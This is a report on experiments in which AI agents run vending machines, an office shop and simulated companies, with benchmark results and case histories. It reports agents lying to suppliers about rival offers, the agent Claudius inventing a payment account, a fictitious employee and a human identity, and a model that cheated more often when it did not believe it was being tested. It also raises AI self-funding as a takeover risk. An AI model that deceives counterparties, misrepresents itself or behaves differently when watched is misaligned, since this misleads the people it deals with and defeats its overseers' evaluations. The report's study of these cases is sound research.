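# Can an AI agent run a business on its own over the long run, and which business functions can it handle?

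## What it means for an AI agent to run a business

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. Since early 2025, researchers have given such agents small businesses to run, some simulated and some real, and told them to make a profit. The businesses include vending machines, an office shop, a store with human clerks, a café and online start-ups. The experiments differ considerably in how much the agent decides, how long it runs and which costs count, so understanding their results requires a few distinctions.

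Many of the experiments come from Andon Labs, a small San Francisco company. Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023, and Axel Backlund joined later. According to AI Engineer's profile *Andon Labs*, the company's main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work unsupervised. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was an early customer. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, Backlund said that Andon Labs first ran unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities for Anthropic, then looked for a public test built on the simplest business it could think of, and chose a vending machine.

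Backlund and Petersson (2025) point out in *Vending-Bench* that an AI system would need to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which AI becomes a threat, so a test of whether it can run a shop is also a test of whether it could fund itself. They concede that developers might optimize their models for the test and so speed up the development of the ability it is meant to detect. In *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the office shop that Claude ran for about a month, Anthropic begins with the economic point that models are more useful if they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. It adds that criminals could use such agents to finance themselves, and that more capable AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight".

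Andon Labs takes a stronger position in *Andon Labs*, its entry in the start-up investor Y Combinator's directory: "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." It wants to study how to control AI in organizations that have no human supervisor. It also began selling outsiders access to Pion, the platform that runs its own agent-run businesses, in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That commercial interest is a reason to treat its optimistic remarks with some caution, though it has been blunt about failures in its published reports.

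### One day in a small shop

Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending machine is a simple example of this loop. The agent starts with $500, a storeroom and a machine with twelve slots, and pays $2 a day for the site. The model only produces text. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, turns that text into action. It consists of the model's tools, notes, reminders, sub-agents and rules. When the model writes a request to send an e-mail or look up the bank balance, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

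In the morning the scaffold reports what the machine sold the day before and whether new mail has come in. The agent opens the mail and finds that a wholesaler has answered yesterday's inquiry with a list of products and prices. It checks its cash balance and its storeroom, and asks for a count of what is left in the machine. Each action, even looking something up, moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

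The agent then has to decide what to do. In the best run that Backlund and Petersson recorded, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 46 cans of Red Bull left and was selling six or seven a day, with peaks of eight to ten at weekends. That was about a week's stock, and a delivery takes several days. The agent ordered 60 more from its supplier at $1.95 each, $117 in all. It places orders by e-mail, giving the product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. If the cans had been selling too slowly, it could have lowered the price or done nothing.

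Someone also has to stock the machine. In the simulation, a second AI agent, called a sub-agent, stands in for a person or a robot. It stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. In the real shop at Anthropic's office, employees of Andon Labs restocked the goods and, according to the agent's instructions, charged by the hour.

Before the day ends, the agent writes notes for tomorrow. It needs them because of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. In most Vending-Bench runs, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It can use a supplier's address from three weeks ago only if it wrote the address down and looks it up again. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent wrote a long summary every day but never reread one. Finally, the agent calls a tool that skips to the next morning, when the loop starts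 over with the new order still on its way.

No single step in the test is hard. The test measures long-run coherence, which is the agent's ability to keep its goals, facts and plans consistent over weeks or months of work. Most runs used around 25 million tokens. An agent that misremembers one delivery date may act on that mistake for weeks. Andon Labs set the length of the successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, at a full simulated year because it expects that models will soon manage entire businesses and will need to stay coherent for that long.

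### The functions of a business and the feedback on each

Running a vending machine involves little of the work of finding customers that most businesses have to do, since people walk past it anyway. The table below splits a small business into eight functions and gives rough timings for a small shop or online seller. Distribution here covers both the channels through which an offer reaches buyers and those used to deliver the goods or service.

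| Function | What tells the agent how it is doing | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to sell | Sales of each product; customers' requests | Daily for goods in stock; perhaps never for goods the shop does not carry |
| Buying | The supplier's quote, then the delivery and the bill | About a day for a quote, several days for the goods |
| Pricing | Units sold at the new price | The next morning, though one day proves little |
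| Finding customers | Visits, clicks, sign-ups, purchases | Hours for clicks; days or weeks for purchases, if any come |
| Distribution | Listings accepted or refused; parcels delivered or lost | Minutes to days |
| Premises and staff | Photographs, messages from staff, inspections, resignations | Minutes for a message; months for a bad lease or a bad hire |
| Bookkeeping | The bank balance, failed payments, letters from the tax office | At once for the balance; months for an error in what the business owes |
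| Customer service | Replies, complaints, refunds, repeat purchases | Minutes for a reply; weeks for repeat purchases |

Quick feedback can mislead an agent even in pricing, which looks like the easiest function to learn because new sales figures arrive every morning. In Backlund and Petersson's simulation, demand varies with the day of the week, the month and the weather, plus random noise, much as it would in a real business. If an agent cuts a price on Friday and sells more on Saturday, sales may have risen only because Saturdays are busy.

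An agent trying to find customers gets little information when it fails. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs, a group that tests agents with real money, gave an agent a working iPhone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a distribution channel it could use. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue. A lack of new revenue can mean a bad product, a bad price or a good product that nobody has seen, and each calls for a different remedy.

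Bookkeeping has the reverse problem, since the first figures can look healthy while the business fails. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an office vending agent that announced a "Happy Hour" and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent later listed this deal as a "major cash injection". It already had the information to add up the costs, but did so only after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. It calculated that the goods it had promised during the promotion would cost about $493,345 to supply, against $40 of revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders.

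Andon Labs found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money, and suspects that their training as helpful chatbots is the cause. The timing of feedback in customer service may make this worse. Customers like low prices and thank the agent for a discount within minutes, while the loss shows up later, in a different place, and the agent sees it only if it looks.

### Three claims about running a business

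People who write about these experiments often conflate three claims that need very different evidence. The first is that an agent performs a business task, such as finding a supplier or answering a complaint. The second is that an agent manages a business, deciding what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire, while humans do the physical work. The third and most demanding is that an agent-run business survives without human decisions, which means that it keeps covering its costs and that nobody corrects, approves or rescues anything.

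In this report, autonomous operation means that no human makes or corrects business decisions. Human intervention means any decision, correction, approval or rescue that a person supplies during a run. Physical labor does not count, so a clerk can move a crate on the agent's instruction without intervening. But if the clerk ignores a foolish instruction, that is an intervention, even though no one will record it. This distinction is hard to enforce in practice, and favorable accounts of an experiment tend to leave such interventions out.

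It is easy to find evidence that agents can perform single tasks. Anthropic's office shop lost money, but its agent quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialties when an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk. Whether agents manage whole businesses is more contested. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Petersson, who describes a store and a café with zero human "decision-makers" and says humans could hardly do much better than the current vending agent. Nine months earlier, Andon Labs' own safety report had described seven office vending machines whose agents made "all business decisions", but a person still completed every purchase, the staff intervened regularly, and no agent made a meaningful profit.

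Models improved in those nine months, and Petersson told a conference audience that agents do better the simpler the operation is, so he may well be right about vending machines. His phrase about decision-makers is harder to accept as it stands, because a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited the company's San Francisco store, Andon Market, in September 2026 and wrote that the agent there still needed people to approve its decisions.

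There is even less evidence on whether an AI agent can keep a business alive without human decisions. A simulated vending machine can run for a year with no human help, but its customers are simulated by a formula. The office vending machines had real customers, but Andon Labs' staff supported them. The closest test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, in which agents ran fifteen real online businesses and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules allowed no human help. But 77 hours is too short to distinguish a business that will fail from one that is just new, and most human founders would also have been losing money by then.

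### Two measures of profit

A business needs money to survive, but it can look profitable on one measure while losing money on another. Contribution margin is the revenue from a sale minus the costs that sale causes, such as the item's wholesale price and the card fee. Full-cost profit is revenue minus all costs, including rent, wages, the developer's charges for running the model, and unbilled human help.

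Suppose an agent's shop sells 400 cans of a drink in a month at $3.00 each. Each can costs $1.95 wholesale and the card company takes $0.10, which leaves $0.95 per sale, or $380 for the month. The shop also pays $60 for its site, $160 for eight hours of restocking and $200 for model usage. These costs total $420, so the shop loses $40. If someone at the parent company also spends five unpaid hours correcting the agent's orders, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the loss is $190. To break even with that time included, the shop would have to sell 600 cans, provided that none of the other costs rose with the extra sales.

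The example also shows that a shop with a positive contribution margin can grow out of a loss if it finds enough buyers, while one that prices below cost loses more with every sale, as the Happy Hour agent did. Even a full-cost profit may not last if it depends on novelty revenue, meaning sales made because buyers are curious about an AI-run business. That curiosity will presumably fade as such businesses become common.

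The cost of model usage is easy for outsiders to overlook, and in some experiments it far exceeds all other costs. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on model usage, and they earned nothing. The original Vending-Bench score adds the agent's cash to the wholesale value of its unsold stock but doesn't deduct the cost of the roughly 25 million tokens used in a run. An agent can therefore show a large gain on the score and still have cost more to run than it made.

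## Managing a simulated company for a year

Most of the evidence on how agents manage a business over many months comes from simulations. Researchers can run a simulated year in hours, repeat it under the same conditions, and be sure that no human helped the agent. But they also decide how customers, suppliers and competitors behave, so a high score shows that an agent can make money in the simulation, not necessarily in a real market.

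### The original Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The strongest models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, are long out of date, but the design is still in use. The agent searches the web for wholesalers near its address and e-mails them. If an e-mail address belongs to a real company, another language model looks up information about that company and writes a realistic reply.

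A formula simulates customers' purchases. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. The formula adjusts normal sales for the agent's price, then for the calendar and the weather. A good variety of products raises sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half.

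Suppose a drink costs $1.95 wholesale, has a reference price of $2.50, normally sells ten a day and has an elasticity of −2. At $2.50, the shop sells ten and keeps $5.50 after paying for the drinks. At $3.00, which is 20% more, it sells about six and keeps $6.30. An agent that tries to sell as many drinks as possible will therefore choose the less profitable price. GPT-4o mini made this kind of mistake: it sold 473 items per run on average, compared with 344 for a human player, but set its prices so low that it finished with much less money.

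The human player was one person who had never seen the task and worked on it for five hours, using the same tools as the models through a chat window. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Every player started with $500, and unsold stock counted toward the final score.

| Player | Average final score | Worst run | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
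| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one session) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67, when the session ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, though the human's session covered only about half as many simulated days as a typical Sonnet run. The spread between runs matters more than the average, since Sonnet increased its starting money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. The human thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which is plausible, but one session can't show how much people's results vary.

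Most of the failures began when the agent told its sub-agent to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's e-mail. The goods were due later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead wrote to executives who did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When it noticed that it was still being charged the $2 daily fee, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. When it was later prompted to continue, it replied that "this is now solely a law enforcement matter."

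Other models broke down differently after similar mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods had arrived, and then sent the supplier legal threats every day, eventually giving it one second to pay $30,926.50. o3-mini began describing its tools in prose instead of calling them, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old e-mail, restocked the machine and started selling again.

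The agents probably didn't fail only because their history no longer fit in the context window. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day the window filled up with the average day sales stopped, and found a correlation of 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled up. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. But nine averages from very uneven runs are not much data, and a long history could still make errors more likely in other ways.

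### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs later replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2, which added problems the company had encountered with its real vending machines. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but now it runs the machine for a simulated year. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Some suppliers quote unreasonably high prices or offer one deal and then deliver another, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

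To cope with all this, the agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens, and the scaffold trims its history to 69,000 tokens. Only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock in the storeroom adds nothing to the score. The leaderboard gives each model's average over five runs, though Andon Labs ran some recent models six times.

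On September 23, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models released in between. The table combines these results for selected models.

| Model | Average bank balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
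|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, more than eight times its $245 lead over Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two models is also smaller than the $1,074 margin on GPT-6 Astra's score.

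According to Andon Labs, the highest-scoring agents use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Some agents also got lower prices by lying to suppliers about rival offers. The steady tool use is an improvement on early 2025, when every model used its tools less and less as a run went on and, on average, stopped selling before the end. The leading agents now keep a simple business going for a simulated year.

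The models also cost little to run compared with what they earn. A simulated year costs $104 in model usage with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Even Astra's cost is only about 5% of the simulated profit.

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting models and found that the record rises by $822 a month. The line accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.95), but a rising line will usually fit a series of records fairly well because records can only go up. The scores of individual releases are much less regular. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 earned just $5,422.

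Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, almost four times the current record, set by Gemini 4 Carbon. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, agents will need nearly five more years to reach that amount, though the trend may well not stay linear for that long. The $63,000 is also only an estimate, so it can't serve as a baseline the way the human player's result did in the first version.

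### CEO-Bench

Running a vending machine involves few decisions, and most of them show results within days. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a Princeton study, has agents run a more complicated business, a simulated subscription software company called NovaMind, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is its cash at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

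The agent manages NovaMind by writing and running programs. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, which hold records such as orders, subscriptions and support tickets. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for product development and server capacity, commission market research, negotiate with corporate customers and post on a simulated social network. At the start of each week, the scaffold wipes the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent maintains.

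The simulation contains 26 customer groups. Every customer has a hidden minimum quality standard that rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product seems to meet it. New prospects come from advertising and word of mouth, and their number also depends on the company's reputation, the season and the economy. Each group responds differently to each advertising channel, and the agent has to work out these differences from its own sales data.

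Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. When a competitor makes a move, it can match between 20% and 50% of the agent's accumulated general improvements. Improvements for one group of customers are harder to copy. The agent pays for development immediately, but the resulting revenue arrives weeks later through monthly bills, so a good strategy can look like a failing one for a long time. In the best Claude Fable 5 run, the account balance had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 and finished at $12.6 million.

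When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, its website, named Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the models that finished above the starting $1 million. In the later version of the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken GPT-5.5's place. The later results include the following:

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
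|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

The ranking uses each model's best run, so it overstates how well the agents would do with a real company, where the owner gets only one attempt. Of the 48 runs across 16 models, 25 ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. According to a footnote on the June website, Claude Fable 5's refusals stopped one of its runs, and in the other two, some requests it refused went to Claude Opus 4.8, so those results were not entirely its own.

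### How fixed rules beat every agent

The program at the top of the table doesn't use a language model. It sets monthly prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three subscription plans on the first day and never changes them. It focuses on one group of customers, and spends $6,000 a day to improve the product for that group and $200 a day on general development. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to that group.

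The program's spending on operations rises with the number of subscribers. Once a week, it moves server capacity by at most one level, toward the cheapest level that would leave a fifth of capacity free. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops spending on development and advertising. It never does market research, negotiates with corporate customers or reads social media.

Part of the program's advantage comes from hindsight. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules over the full 500 days and kept the best one. They used the same random seed (the number that determines the simulation's chance events) for the rules and for the agents. The program also looks up the best advertising channel for its chosen group in the simulator's own table and buys ads there, while the agents had to find that channel by spending money and studying the results. A fairer comparison would choose the rules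 on one seed and test them on another.

But hindsight is probably only part of the explanation. The program puts about 97% of its development budget into improvements for one group, where competitors are slow to catch up. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into such targeted work, Claude Opus 4.8 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt every time, 11%. The better agents seem to have moved toward a similar policy, but they spent money on experiments along the way. The program also sticks to its plan. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then lost all of it midway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420.

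Chen and colleagues also estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion. The best agent finished with less than 1% of that. The estimate deserves little weight because it assumes that NovaMind wins and keeps all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept, then roughly halves the result to allow for practical difficulties. The researchers call it a rough measure of the room for improvement and don't claim that anyone could carry out the strategy.

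They also tried a 50-day version, in which no model finished with more money than it started with. They take this as a sign that agents are weak even at short-term goals. But the most successful year-long run had large losses at day 30, so a loss after 50 days may only mean that investments hadn't paid off yet.

A model's CEO-Bench score also depends heavily on its scaffold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less in their developers' coding tools (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) than in the researchers' own minimal scaffold.

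### From simulated profit to real profit

The best argument for simulations is that they allow fair comparisons between models. If a real shop fails, the cause could be the agent, the location, the season or bad luck, and nobody can run the same months again with a different model. Simulations also expose weaknesses. An agent that tries to restock a machine with goods that haven't arrived will probably make the same mistake in a real storeroom, where more can go wrong. Success is harder to interpret, because it may depend on something the designers made easier than it is in a real business.

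Customer demand is the most important example. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make it more realistic in *AutoVend*. Their agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, restocking them from a shared warehouse and paying for each visit. They built the demand model from six months of sales records for 99 real machines, then tested it on eight weeks of sales that they had not used to build it. Its prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the actual figure. For single machines in single weeks, its errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's average over the previous four weeks.

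This is a better check than most simulations get, but it leaves out the effect of price. Shi and colleagues chose the price elasticities themselves, with sizes between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the type of site, and did not test how customers respond when a price changes. In the simplest textbook model, where the elasticity has a constant size *e*, the most profitable price is *e*/(*e* − 1) times what the item costs the seller. With an elasticity of 2.4, the seller should charge about 71% more than cost, and with 3.5 only 40% more. The best price an agent learns in the simulation therefore depends on the designers' assumption, and the agent could lose money by charging the same price on a real machine.

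AutoVend also repeats one of the more discouraging results from CEO-Bench. Shi and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of them did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock. A shop owner's sensible alternative to an AI agent is often ordinary software like this, which costs almost nothing to run, so a simulation that compares agents only with one another can't show whether they are worth paying for.

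Results don't carry over well from one simulation to another. Claude Fable 5 was the best model on CEO-Bench, but it earned only about $5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-5.5 made $7,524. This is a reason to doubt that either score predicts results in a real business. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because an agent in Vending-Bench 2 can earn steadily by repeating the same routine once it has found good products and suppliers, while NovaMind, the company in CEO-Bench, has to make large investments that pay off much later.

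A bigger difference from most real businesses is that agents in these simulations hardly have to attract customers. In Vending-Bench 2, customers turn up on their own, which is reasonable for a machine in a busy place but removes the problem that ruins many new businesses. CEO-Bench includes advertising, but its customers respond to spending according to a formula, and the product is represented only by a number for quality. The agent never has to think of something people want or persuade a stranger to trust it. In Andon Labs' real-money test, where agents had to do both, an online business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177.

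The suppliers in Vending-Bench may also be too easy to persuade. Chen and colleagues object that a language model plays the supplier, so an agent can win better terms with promises that no real wholesaler would believe. They avoided this problem in CEO-Bench by using fixed rules to decide almost every outcome, including whether a corporate customer accepts an offer. But a real buyer might reject an offer for a reason the designers never thought of, which fixed rules would miss.

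Agents can also recognize that they are in a test. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected this on Vending-Bench 2 and remembered the original paper, including the three numbers used to simulate each product's sales. According to 新智元, the agent treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score.

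Recognizing a test can raise or lower an agent's score. Fable 5.2's suspicion seems to have made it too timid, but an agent that remembered the demand formula could use it to set better prices. An agent that knows it is being tested could also behave more honestly than it would in a real shop. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment in which the model cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The size of the effect in general is unknown. Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about how those choices changed.

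The rising trend on Vending-Bench 2 is good evidence that future agents will be better at the things the simulation rewards, such as tracking stock, bargaining with suppliers and sticking to a plan for months. A real vending machine in a busy office needs much the same skills, so its profits might well rise with the scores. But the $822 a month depends on how many customers the designers chose to simulate and how much they set those customers to pay, so it doesn't forecast real income. Better buying also does very little for a business with hardly any customers, since saving 20 cents on each of four items adds only 80 cents to profit.

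## Buying, pricing and stocking a small real shop

Project Vend put an agent much like the one in Vending-Bench in charge of a real shop, where customers could argue with it. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days, using almost the same code as the simulation but replacing the simulated parts. Anthropic provided space in its San Francisco office, where in spring 2025 the shop consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

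### The first month

The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the experimenters told it that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. They also told it that each slot held about ten products and the storeroom about 30 of each, and warned it not to order much more than that. Andon Labs staff could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and would answer questions for free.

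Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. It also had an e-mail tool for contacting wholesalers, but the messages went only to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. People carried the goods and presumably bought them from the real sellers.

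Anthropic's employees used Slack to order whatever they liked from Claudius, though Backlund had expected it to work like a snack buyer, studying its sales figures and occasionally trying out a new product. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and others followed with orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Claudius started a "Custom Concierge" service for advance orders after another employee suggested it. It found suppliers quickly and turned down requests for sensitive items and for instructions for making harmful substances.

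Claudius was much worse at pricing. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so it sold potentially high-margin goods at a loss. It raised a price in response to strong demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future decisions, and passed up a profit of about $85.

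Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. At 25% off, the example shop would keep $0.20 on each can instead of $0.95, and would have to sell nearly five times as many cans to earn the same amount. Claudius called the employee's objection an excellent point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

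It also made up an account on the payment app Venmo and, for a time, told customers to pay into it. The shop could have lost the full price of a sale this way.

The shop lost money in its first month, and the losses continued after that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025. According to Anthropic, the shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

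Claudius also went through an episode, mostly unrelated to trading, in which it acted as if it were human. On March 31, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an invented employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April 1. Its notes recorded a made-up meeting in which security staff told it that it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to work.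 Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. It attributed many of the errors to missing tools and to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, and predicted that better tools, prompts and models would fix most of them.

### What changed in phase two

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that tested this prediction. Andon Labs upgraded the model, expanded the scaffold and added two more agents. The shop, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", grew to four machines.

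| Change | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 | Better judgment in general | No separate figure |
| Customer records | Keeping track of customers, suppliers and orders | No separate figure |
| Purchase cost visible for every item in stock | Avoiding sales at a loss | No separate figure |
| Web browser and deeper search | Comparing suppliers, prices and delivery times | Anthropic says they helped a lot |
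| Payment links | Collecting money before placing an order | No separate figure |
| Required research before each quote | Realistic prices and delivery dates | Higher prices and longer waits; among the most useful changes |
| AI chief executive | Pressure to meet financial targets | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
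| Merchandise agent | Designing and ordering custom goods | Decent profits on many products |
| Second machine in San Francisco, one each in New York and London | Serving more of Anthropic's staff | No separate figure |

The results improved considerably. According to The Decoder, the combined business made a profit every week from October until the chart ends in December. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, saying that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated". It also jokes that the shop was expanding abroad before it could reliably make money on even its most popular items.

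It is hard to know how much each change contributed, because Andon Labs kept adjusting the setup while it switched models and never ran two versions side by side. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Still, Anthropic's view that the required procedures helped most is plausible, because they addressed the cause of the worst losses. In phase one, Claudius often answered requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its phase two prompt required it to look up the price and delivery date before replying.

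The merchandise agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other custom goods. Its branded stress ball was the shop's best-selling product and, according to The Decoder, had a margin of more than 40%. "Vendings and Stuff" hats sold at a 50% loss, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube. Doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could add logos itself, though Anthropic does not say whether the shop paid for the machine.

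Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. People also stopped several bad decisions. When an engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions to be bought in January, Claudius and the AI chief executive were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side compensating the other if the market price moved. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

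### Why the AI chief executive added little

Andon Labs created the chief executive, Seymour Cash, because Claudius kept putting its customers' wishes ahead of its finances. Andon Labs prompted Seymour to prioritize profit. Seymour set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to Seymour and ask it to approve financial decisions.

Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. The fall in discounts also looks better than it was, because refunds tripled at the same time. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs it $10, so the shop may still have given away as much money as before. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour, its chief executive.

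One likely reason is that both agents ran on the same model. A supervisor can catch a mistake only if it judges the case differently, and Seymour shared most of Claudius's weaknesses. Seymour also seems to have relied on Claudius for information about customers. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour would start out strict about margins, Claudius would explain that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same opinion.

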